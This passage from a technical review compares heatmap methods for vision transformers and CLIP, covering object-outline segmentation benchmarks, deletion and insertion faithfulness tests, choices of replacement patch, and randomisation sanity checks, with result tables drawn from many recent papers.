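In the plain map, the bicycle looks almost as important for "dog" as the dog does. Subtracting the average removes most of this effect. Both kinds of subtraction amount to changing the text vector, since the inner product is linear:

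$$s_i(t) - s_i(t') = \langle c_{token}^{i},\, t - t'\rangle$$

For the average map, t′ is the average of all the class vectors, so the map depends on which classes are in the list. If the list contained only dog breeds, the average would include most of what makes a patch look like a dog, and the map would show what distinguishes one breed from the others.

### Signs, and models without a text encoder

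Balasubramanian and colleagues colour positive scores red and negative scores blue. In a plain map, a blue patch counts against the text, but in a map with the average subtracted, it only means that the patch supports this class less than it supports the average class.

The zero point of a plain map is also partly a convention, because every patch receives an equal share of layer normalisation's fixed vector. Dividing that vector differently between the patches and the rest of the sum would raise or lower all the scores by the same amount. The pattern would stay the same, but some patches could change from red to blue.

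For DeiT and other models without a text encoder, each token's piece must first pass through the component's linear map into CLIP space. If c_{i,t} is now the piece that component i takes from token t, and u is the text vector, then

$$u^{T} f_i(c_i) = \sum_t u^{T} f_i(c_{i,t})$$

so the token scores still add up to the component's score. However, CompAlign trains the maps on whole contributions, never on the pieces from single tokens. The total could be accurate even if the split between tokens is less so.

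Balasubramanian and colleagues use the component score to choose which components to show for a property. In their DeiT examples, the highlighted areas correspond to the text. Like the retrieval galleries, these examples are a few selected images.

### The rival methods

Both founding papers compared their maps with older ways of explaining a model's output. The main ones work as follows:

- Raw attention shows how much attention the class token pays to each patch. It ignores what the heads take from the patch.
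- Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to follow information through all the layers. It averages the heads in each layer, adds a term for the information that stays in place, and multiplies the resulting matrices together.
- GradCAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, was designed for convolutional networks. It weights each internal feature map by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part.
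- The relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, from 2021, passes the class score backwards through the network and gives each attention weight a share of it. It multiplies these shares by gradients, keeps the positive values, averages over heads and combines the layers much as rollout does.

Raw attention and rollout don't use the text, so they give the same map for "dog" as for "bicycle", whereas GradCAM and the relevance method give a different map for each class.

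### The outline test

ImageNet-Segmentation contains 4,276 ImageNet validation images with outlines of the objects. Researchers make a map for the name of the image's class, enlarge it to the size of the picture, and apply a threshold, so that every pixel counts as either object or background. They then compare the result with the outline in three ways:

- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two agree.
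- Mean overlap, usually written mIoU for "mean intersection over union", divides the area that both label as object by the area that at least one labels as object. It does the same for the background and averages the two results.
- Average precision uses the scores before thresholding. It is high if the pixels of the object have higher scores than the rest.

Suppose an object covers 30 of 100 pixels, and a map marks 30 pixels, 20 of them correctly. The map classifies those 20 pixels and 60 background pixels correctly, so its pixel accuracy is 80%. The overlap is 20/40 = 0.5 for the object and 60/80 = 0.75 for the background, which gives a mean of 0.625. A map that marks nothing would still have a pixel accuracy of 70%, but its mean overlap would be only 0.35. Mean overlap is therefore the stricter measure when objects are small.

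A map made of patches can't follow an outline exactly. On a 14 × 14 grid, each patch is 16 pixels wide, so even an ideal map would lose some accuracy along the edges.

### Scores for head-based maps

These are the results that Gandelsman and colleagues reported for CLIP in 2023, in per cent:

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 60.6 | 40.6 | 74.5 |
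| Raw attention | 65.7 | 43.8 | 76.1 |
| GradCAM | 70.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 |
| Relevance method (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) | 69.2 | 47.5 | 78.3 |
| Token contributions | 75.2 | 54.5 | 81.6 |

The token contributions score highest on every measure. They beat the relevance method by 7 points in mean overlap and 3.3 points in average precision. In pixel accuracy, the next best method is GradCAM, 4.9 points behind. Subtracting the average map may account for part of the lead, because it removes what the maps for all classes share.

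Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the same test on four other models in 2024. The code for the relevance method didn't support MaxViT or Swin. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, mean overlap and average precision:

| Model | Token contributions | Relevance method | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 77.2 / 52.9 / 83.1 | 73.1 / 47.9 / 78.7 | 65.3 / 46.3 / 71.3 |
| DINO | 75.8 / 48.6 / 81.1 | 73.1 / 45.4 / 80.8 | 70.5 / 43.1 / 74.8 |
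| MaxViT | 71.6 / 42.4 / 72.4 | – | 47.3 / 17.1 / 42.4 |
| Swin | 71.4 / 43.4 / 76.2 | – | 59.7 / 23.6 / 53.7 |

The lead is clear for DeiT and smaller for DINO, where average precision is only 0.3 points higher than with the relevance method. For MaxViT and Swin, the large margins come more from GradCAM's poor results than from the quality of the new maps. On MaxViT, GradCAM labelled fewer than half the pixels correctly, which is worse than labelling each one by coin toss. The new maps also do worse on these two models than on DeiT, possibly because both models merge tokens, which leaves their later layers with fewer, larger squares.

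### Maps from neurons

Maps can also come from neurons instead of attention heads. In their 2024 paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues used the second-order effect, which is a neuron's effect on the output through later attention heads. They found that each neuron's effect lies close to one direction in CLIP space, so they could compare that direction with the embedding of a class name. They chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 of a Base-size model whose directions had the largest absolute inner products with this embedding. They then averaged these neurons' activations on each patch, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and set the threshold at 0.5.

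| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean overlap | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance method | 68.9 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| Raw attention | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Token contributions through heads | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neuron activations | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

The neuron maps are slightly better than the head-based maps on every measure, with a lead of 0.9 points in mean overlap. The head-based method scored 3.6 points higher here than in the 2023 paper, so small differences are meaningful only between results in the same table.

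More surprisingly, raw attention narrowly beats the relevance method on all three measures, although it does not use the text. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a map that finds the subject will do well whatever class it is supposed to explain. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a map responds to the text.

Like the activation maps of autoencoder features, the neuron maps show where the chosen neurons are active, not how much each patch adds to the image's match with the text. The text is used only to choose the neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues observe that the head-based maps tend to highlight distinctive parts of an object, while the neuron maps cover more of the object. This helps the neuron maps match object outlines, but they may not explain CLIP's output any better.

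### Neuron-head pairs in a ResNet

For CLIP's ResNet encoders, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* splits the output of the final attention layer into one term for each combination of neuron n, head h and position i:

$$r_i^{n,h} = a_i^{h}\, z_i^{n}\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

Here a is the attention weight, z is the neuron's activation at that position, and W is a fixed vector for the pair. The paper found that using a single direction per pair kept ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, while using a single direction per neuron reduced it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows almost directly from the formula, since a and z are single numbers and only W has a direction. A neuron's total contribution mixes the directions of all the heads, so one direction can't capture it fully.

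Splitting neurons into neuron-head pairs can separate meanings that a single neuron combines. One neuron responds to butterflies in general, while the pair it forms with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. But many pairs still respond to several unrelated things.

To find the pixels that belong to a class, the method works as follows:

1. It picks the 20,000 pairs whose directions are most similar to the class name.
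2. For each pair, it takes the neuron's activation map and the head's heatmap for the class name.
3. It multiplies the two maps position by position and adds up the products over all the pairs.

In a picture of a dog and a cat, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlighted the cat. Multiplying them by the head maps reduced this error.

The method was tested on PASCAL Context, a harder benchmark than ImageNet-Segmentation. The model must choose among dozens of classes for every pixel, and the score is the overlap averaged over the classes. A mean overlap of 25% here can't be compared with 55% on ImageNet-Segmentation, where the model only has to separate object from background.

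The pairs reached 26.2%, compared with 24.7% for head maps alone and 16.5% for neuron maps alone. MaskCLIP, an older method, reached 22.8% with the same ResNet, which is 1.9 points below the head maps and 3.4 below the pairs. According to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), MaskCLIP removes the final layer's mixing between patches and keeps only the values.

The gain may not come from choosing meaningful pairs. Using only the 100 best-matching pairs gave a lower score, 20.0%, even though adding more pairs made the maps noisier and sharply reduced the match with the text. The researchers had expected fewer pairs to work better. Perhaps many weakly related maps help because their errors partly cancel out.

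### Where the early results stand in 2026

By 2026, researchers had mostly moved on to benchmarks that require a class for every pixel. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests token contributions on this kind of benchmark. It takes the contributions from one layer at a time instead of summing them across all layers, and otherwise interprets them in CLIP space much as Gandelsman and colleagues do.

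They first used the boxes drawn around objects in COCO. One test averages the vectors inside a box and asks which class name matches best. The other asks whether the patch that best matches the object's name lies inside the box. These are the results for a Base-size CLIP model with 16-pixel patches:

| Vectors read | Correct name for the box | Best patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | 11.3% | 19.9% |
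| Last-layer values, without attention weights | 8.4% | 21.8% |
| Contributions, fourth layer from the end | 7.9% | 38.4% |
| Contributions, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% |

The final patch tokens match the object's name slightly less well inside the box than outside it, although they are the obvious place to look for local information. The contributions do far better, and Liu and colleagues traced much of the difference to the addition that follows attention in the last layer. The attention output alone gave the correct name for 35.7% of the boxes, but adding it to the existing tokens reduced this to 15.1%.

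The advantage is much smaller when every pixel must be assigned a class. Averaged over five benchmarks, last-layer contributions had a mean overlap of 25.6%, compared with 11.9% for the final patch tokens and 26.3% for the last-layer values without attention weights. With a single head, the attention weight can't change which class scores highest, because it multiplies a patch's scores for all classes by the same number. With several heads, the weights change how the heads are combined but apparently don't improve the choice of class. They do help with the different task of showing where a class has most influence on the output.

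The full TraceCLIP method reached 39.8%. It uses the contributions to roughly guess each patch's class, then shares information between similar patches, but limits sharing across a boundary between two confident guesses. Sharing between similar patches alone gave 37.5%, so the boundaries from the contributions added 2.3 points.

PASCAL Context gives a rough idea of how the methods compare. The studies prepared the images differently, so small gaps mean little.

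| Method | CLIP model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch tokens | Base/16 | 8.8% |
| Last-layer contributions | Base/16 | 22.9% |
| Head maps | ResNet | 24.7% |
| Neuron-head pairs | ResNet | 26.2% |
| MaskCLIP | Base/16 | 26.4% |
| TraceCLIP | Base/16 | 36.6% |
| SC-CLIP | Base/16 | 40.1% |

SC-CLIP, which Bai and colleagues first described in 2024, changes how patches attend to each other. Liu and colleagues left it out of their comparison, so their claim to beat the strongest earlier methods is too broad.

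Methods that bring in other models do better still. *CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 51.0% over ten benchmarks, compared with 45.7% for the same group's earlier system, CorrCLIP, and 46.6% for ReME, another method from 2025. CorrCLIPv2 needs no further training, but it uses models that others have trained, including one that outlines objects without naming them. It lets patches in CLIP's last layer share information only within these outlines. It also looks up similar objects in a bank made from about 118,000 unlabelled photographs and averages their features. Finally, it gives all the pixels within an outline the class that most of them had.

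Head-based maps label pixels far less accurately than the best training-free methods, but that doesn't make them worse explanations. CorrCLIPv2 improves its score with two steps that discard information a heatmap is supposed to show. One takes a vote within an outline, so the result no longer shows which parts of the object CLIP relied on. The other averages the features of objects from other photographs, so the result no longer describes CLIP's treatment of this photograph alone.

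### What object outlines can't test

Zhang and colleagues use the bank of photographs because an object's surroundings can change how CLIP represents it. Their example is a cat in a dark cage, which CLIP may place closer to "fence" than to "cat". A faithful map of CLIP's output for such a picture would have to attribute part of that output to the cage, and the outline test would count this as an error. The same would apply to the Waterbirds photographs, where removing location heads showed that CLIP relies on the background.

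In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues created more extreme cases by generating pictures that combined one object with others chosen to mislead CLIP. When CLIP gave the wrong answer, the head-based maps showed that the misleading objects contributed most to it. In one picture of a horse, the horse contributed least. These maps would match an outline of the horse poorly, but they seem to explain the mistake better than a neat silhouette would.

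A faithful map can also score low when the model doesn't use the background. Suppose a dog covers 40 of 100 pixels, and the model recognises it only by its face, which covers 8. A map that marks exactly the face has an overlap of 8/40 = 0.2 for the object and 60/92 = 0.65 for the background, a mean of about 0.43. A map that marks the whole dog would score 1, even though four fifths of the marked area had no effect on the model's answer.

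ImageNet-Segmentation also supplies the correct class for every image, so it doesn't test whether a map for "bicycle" marks little or nothing in a photograph that has no bicycle. The neuron maps would currently fail such a test, because each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and so always marks something. Benchmarks with many classes are better in this respect, since marking the wrong class lowers the score.

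These scores are weak evidence about maps for colour, texture or pattern, because the outline test uses class names and the main results add up the contributions of all the heads. A map for "striped pattern" uses one head or a few, and it should mark the stripes on a towel without marking a plain towel beside it. Comparing the map with an outline of the striped towel doesn't test this. For a location such as "beach", the correct area may be almost everything except the object. COCO-Stuff, which labels backgrounds such as sky and grass as well as objects, comes closest to testing maps for locations. Last-layer contributions had a mean overlap of only 14.7% there, though choosing among 171 classes is hard for any method. Testing the property maps would require pictures in which people have outlined the striped, red or furry areas, whatever objects they belong to.

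## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect what the model uses

Object outlines can show whether a heatmap falls on the object. Researchers test whether the model relies on the marked patches by removing them and running the model again.

### Removing patches in order

A deletion test removes an image's patches in order of their heatmap scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. If the heatmap is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the patches back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Researchers summarise the curve of outputs from either test by the area under it (AUC).

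One can also remove the lowest-ranked patches first, in which case the output should hold up for a long time. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, combine the two orders of removal into one score:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{least important first}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

Suppose that an image has four patches, which show a dog's face, its body, some grass and the sky. The model's score for "dog" is 0.9, and a heatmap ranks the patches in the order just given. Here are the model's scores after each removal, with their average as the area:

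| Patches removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least important first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.55 |
| Most important first | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.15 |

The faithfulness score is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Another heatmap might rank the body above the face. If the model's score is 0.8 without the body and 0.3 with the body alone, the areas are 0.50 and 0.25, and the faithfulness score falls to 0.25. Reversing a ranking changes the sign of its score, so random rankings score zero on average.

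The score depends only on the order of the patches, so it doesn't measure whether a patch's contribution has the right size. A heatmap that gives the face 0.6 and the body 0.1 scores no higher than one that gives them 0.6 and 0.59.

### Results on vision transformers

Su and Luo tested their own method, BiCAM, on a Base-size vision transformer. They set the 196 patches of each image to zero one at a time. These are the results on ImageNet:

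| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.27 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.37 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.38 |

BiCAM scored slightly higher overall than AG-CAM, which combines attention with gradients, entirely because it did better when the least important patches were removed first. AG-CAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first. Attention rollout scored far lower than BiCAM, and the gap was wider on photographs with objects of two classes, where rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18 on two datasets and BiCAM scored 0.46 and 0.44.

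BiCAM builds its maps in much the same way as the component heatmaps, but it uses the gradient of the class score instead of a fixed text vector, softens the attention weights, and leaves out the first third of the layers.

Because many photographs have their subject in the middle, it helps to compare such scores with that of a map that always marks the centre. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) makes this comparison. On its measure, which also contrasts the two orders of removal, a random map scored 0.02 on ImageNet and the centre map 1.26. Six of the seven explanation methods scored between 7.1 and 8.7, so they do more than find the middle of the picture, but the seventh scored only 1.31.

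For CLIP, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, ran deletion and insertion tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, weights the values in the last attention layer by the gradient of the match with the text and by a softened version of the attention weights. At each of 100 steps, they removed or added 0.5% of the pixels and measured zero-shot accuracy. These are the areas for maps of the correct class:

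| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 |
| GradCAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |

GAME is a later, simpler version of the relevance method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. CLIPSurgery maps the similarity between each patch and the text. Grad-ECLIP clearly performs best on the deletion test, but its lead over CLIPSurgery on the insertion test is not statistically significant.

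The tests stop after half the pixels, so the deletion images are at least half complete and the insertion images at most half complete. Even a random ranking should therefore have a negative difference, so a negative difference doesn't mean that a map is worse than random. Stopping halfway also means that these numbers aren't comparable with Su and Luo's.

Zhao and colleagues also asked 34 people to predict which of two captions CLIP would match better with an image. Accuracy rose from 67.6% without Grad-ECLIP's maps to 80.0% with them. Everyone saw the examples without maps first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

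The broadest comparison, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It tested 13 heatmap methods on eight models, including a ResNet, a plain vision transformer, Swin and MaxViT, using the same 1,000 images throughout. One of its two faithfulness measures changes 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlates the heatmap's total for those pixels with the change in the output. The average correlation was close to zero for every combination of method and model (−0.072 to 0.085), and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). The other measure covers the image step by step. Differences between methods were closer to significance on this measure (p = 0.055 after correction), but GradCAM's score varied between models (0.229 on the ResNet and −0.093 on MaxViT).

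Nishankar and colleagues limit this finding to their settings, and it doesn't show that all the maps are equally faithful. Changing 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, may be too little to affect the output reliably. They also took the absolute value of every heatmap score, so a patch that counts strongly against a class ranks as highly as one that counts equally strongly for it.

In one test, a heatmap method's success on one model was a poor guide to its success on another. The methods were ranked on each model by how often the brightest pixel of the map fell inside a box around the object. The rankings for different models had an average correlation of only 0.35.

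### Tests of maps built from contributions

Few researchers seem to have tested component heatmaps this way. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest such test on vision transformers in *LeGrad*. They compared their own method with the token contributions of Gandelsman and colleagues, which they call TextSpan after the naming algorithm. LeGrad measures how strongly an image's match with a text responds to small changes in each layer's attention weights.

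The tests ran four sizes of CLIP on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using heatmaps for the correct class. They covered up to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the least important or the most important. The table shows the area under the accuracy curve for least important first minus the area for most important first, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Method | Base/16 | Large/14 | Huge/14 | bigG/14 |
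|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 21.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 | −10.3 |
| Raw attention | 26.7 | 23.7 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| CheferCAM (the same method as GAME) | 31.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| LeGrad | 38.3 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Token contributions | 38.6 | 38.3 | 42.8 | 43.9 |

The token contributions score within one point of LeGrad in every model and 7 to 14 points above CheferCAM. This is good evidence for the token contributions, especially since the developers of a rival method ran the test.

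The test covers only maps for class names in CLIP, summed over all the heads. There seems to be no such test of maps from a single head, of maps for a property such as "striped pattern", or of the maps that Balasubramanian and colleagues made for DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT. Without one, we can only guess how the patches marked in these maps affect the model's output. A simple test would be to cover the stripes on a towel, then cover a plain area of the same size instead, and compare how far the match with "striped pattern" falls.

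In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that writes text about images. They used almost the same formula to map which image tokens contribute directly to each word the model writes. They then removed the top 5% of pixels from 1,000 COCO images and measured the likelihood of the model's original caption, on a scale from 0 for a blank image to 100 for the full image. Their maps lowered the likelihood to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for the next best method. The insertion results were mixed. With 15% of the pixels added back, their maps reached 14.4 and a rival method reached 23.5. Gong and colleagues chose direct contributions because they take little compute, and acknowledge that other maps may be more faithful.

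### Why an exact sum can mislead about removal

As with heads, removing a patch does not necessarily lower a score by the amount that the patch contributes. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compared each image part's contribution with the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for its own model, which builds its explanations from isolated parts, and at most 0.34 for the competing methods. An ordinary vision transformer doesn't isolate its patches, even when their contributions add up exactly to the score.

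Attention is one obstacle, because a head's remaining weights grow when a token disappears. Let token j have weight α_j and let s_j be the score of its value with the text, so that its contribution is α_j s_j. If s is the head's total score, removing the token lowers the total by

$$\frac{\alpha_j\,(s_j - s)}{1-\alpha_j}$$

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a dog, grass and sky, and their values score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1. The contributions are 0.5, 0.12 and 0.02, for a total of 0.64. Removing the dog lowers the total by 0.36 instead of 0.5, because its weight goes to the grass and sky. Removing the grass raises the total by about 0.10 despite its positive contribution, because the grass scored below the head's average and most of its weight goes to the dog.

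Cosine similarity causes a similar problem even if nothing else in the model changes. In the earlier toy example, two patches contributed (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5), and the image's cosine with "striped pattern" at (1, 0) was 0.75, of which the second patch's share was 0.25. Subtracting that patch's contribution leaves (0.6, 0.3), which raises the cosine to 0.89. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025), which studies learned features in CLIP, derives a correction for this. It lowers a feature's importance if the feature points the same way as the whole image vector and the match is already good.

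The length of the image vector affects all classes equally, so tests that measure accuracy avoid this problem. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) recommends a similar precaution for language models, where removing components shrinks the running total. It measures the correct word's score minus that of its strongest competitor. With raw scores instead, the ratio of actual to predicted effects in GPT-2 was negative.

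Another obstacle is that earlier layers mix information between tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this in a vision transformer trained to count objects. Moving the middle-layer token of one object from a two-object image into the matching place in an image with only that object changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, so the token held information about the other object. Removing a patch from the image also changes what the remaining tokens hold, and later layers may compensate for the loss, as they do in self-repair.

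Some background tokens are an extreme case of mixing information across patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that large vision transformers use a few tokens in plain areas, such as sky or a wall, to store information about the whole image. These tokens have unusually long vectors and keep little information about their own patch. Darcet and colleagues then trained the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can hold this information instead. The long vectors in the background disappeared.

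Bousselham and colleagues noticed the same pattern in CLIP, where raw attention often highlights a few isolated points in the background. A component heatmap may also highlight such a point, which would correctly show where the class token got its information. But the part of the image at that point, such as a patch of sky, may be irrelevant, and covering it might not change the model's output.

### What replaces a removed patch

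A model can't process an image with a hole in it, so something must replace a removed patch. A black square may look like an object, and an image with many black squares is unlike the training images. The model's output may then fall because the image is unusual, regardless of what the removed patches showed.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) measured how much removing random patches changes a model's predictions. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most ways of removing them worked well. As more patches were removed, predictions changed increasingly in models without extra training on incomplete images. After such training, blanking patches and hiding them from the attention layers worked about equally well. However, the extra training changes the model that the heatmap is supposed to explain.

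The choice of replacement can also change which method ranks best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacements on a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations. The ranking of methods by deletion depended too much on the replacement to be reliable, though the ranking by insertion was somewhat more stable.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found the same problem in a model that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or hid them from the attention layers (attention masking). The table shows the deletion area (lower is better) for a random order and three of the seven methods they studied.

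| Replacement | Random order | GradCAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The black patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so they probably damaged the predictions wherever they appeared. A researcher who used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was much use.

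Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch from the computation. That is a good reason, but masking still increases the remaining attention weights, and it doesn't prevent the drift in models that never trained on incomplete images. The study is also small, with 116 test scans, and its model was right 57% of the time.

Even when the removed patches are always replaced in the same way, the order of removal can change the result. On DeiT, the method in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) beat its baseline by an average of 4 points when the least important patches were removed first, but lost in half of the cases, by up to 1.2 points, when the most important were removed first. Reporting both areas, as Su and Luo do, is therefore better than reporting only their difference.

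### Randomised models

A sanity check by Adebayo and colleagues replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and makes the heatmap again, so it needs no replacement patches. If the map looks much the same, it can't be explaining what the model learned. A map that only traces edges in the photograph, for example, would stay the same however the model changed. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produce similar maps even when the weights or the training labels are random.

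*Keeping Parts Honest* applied this check to its model by randomising first the final part and then the fine-tuned layers. The correlation between the old and new contributions fell to zero on photographs of birds and aircraft. Component heatmaps should also pass, since their formula uses the trained weights at every step, but no one seems to have published this check for them. Passing would show little, because a map can depend on the weights and still rank the patches badly.

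### Conclusions that survive a change of test

Small differences between the leading methods depend on how the test is run. The ranking of GradCAM and gradient attention rollout in the MRI study changes with what replaces the removed parts of the image, and the ranking of BiCAM and AG-CAM changes with the order of removal. Papers often report a lead of one or two hundredths for a new method, which is therefore weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

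Attention rollout did worse than the best class-specific methods in every removal test above that included both, whether on ImageNet classifiers, CLIP or the MRI model. Part of the reason is that rollout ignores the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's maps over all the classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than rollout's 0.413. Component heatmaps also have the advantage of using the text, so their lead over rollout is weak evidence for the value of splitting the model into components. Their lead over CheferCAM is stronger evidence because CheferCAM also uses the text.

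The difference between matching an outline and being faithful also appears in several independent studies:

- In Bousselham and colleagues' tests on the Base model, LeGrad had a mean overlap of 58.7% with object outlines and the token contributions only 40.3%, but the two were almost equal when patches were removed.
- CLIPSurgery matched outlines better than Grad-ECLIP, with an overlap of 0.35 against 0.29, but did worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that it marks the whole object almost evenly, so the most important pixels don't go first.
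- Softening BiCAM's attention weights further raised its faithfulness from 0.46 to 0.49 on one dataset, while its overlap with the objects fell from 0.37 to 0.21.

Some of this difference comes from the threshold that turns a heatmap into an outline. Removal tests and average precision depend only on how the heatmap ranks the patches, and the token contributions nearly equalled LeGrad on average precision (81.4% against 82.5%). A map can therefore have low overlap because its brightness values are wrong, even if it ranks the patches correctly.

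Token contributions do well across four sizes of CLIP and both orders of removal. But Bousselham and colleagues didn't vary what replaced the removed content, and the MRI study shows that this choice can matter a lot. Repeating their comparison using attention masking would be useful.
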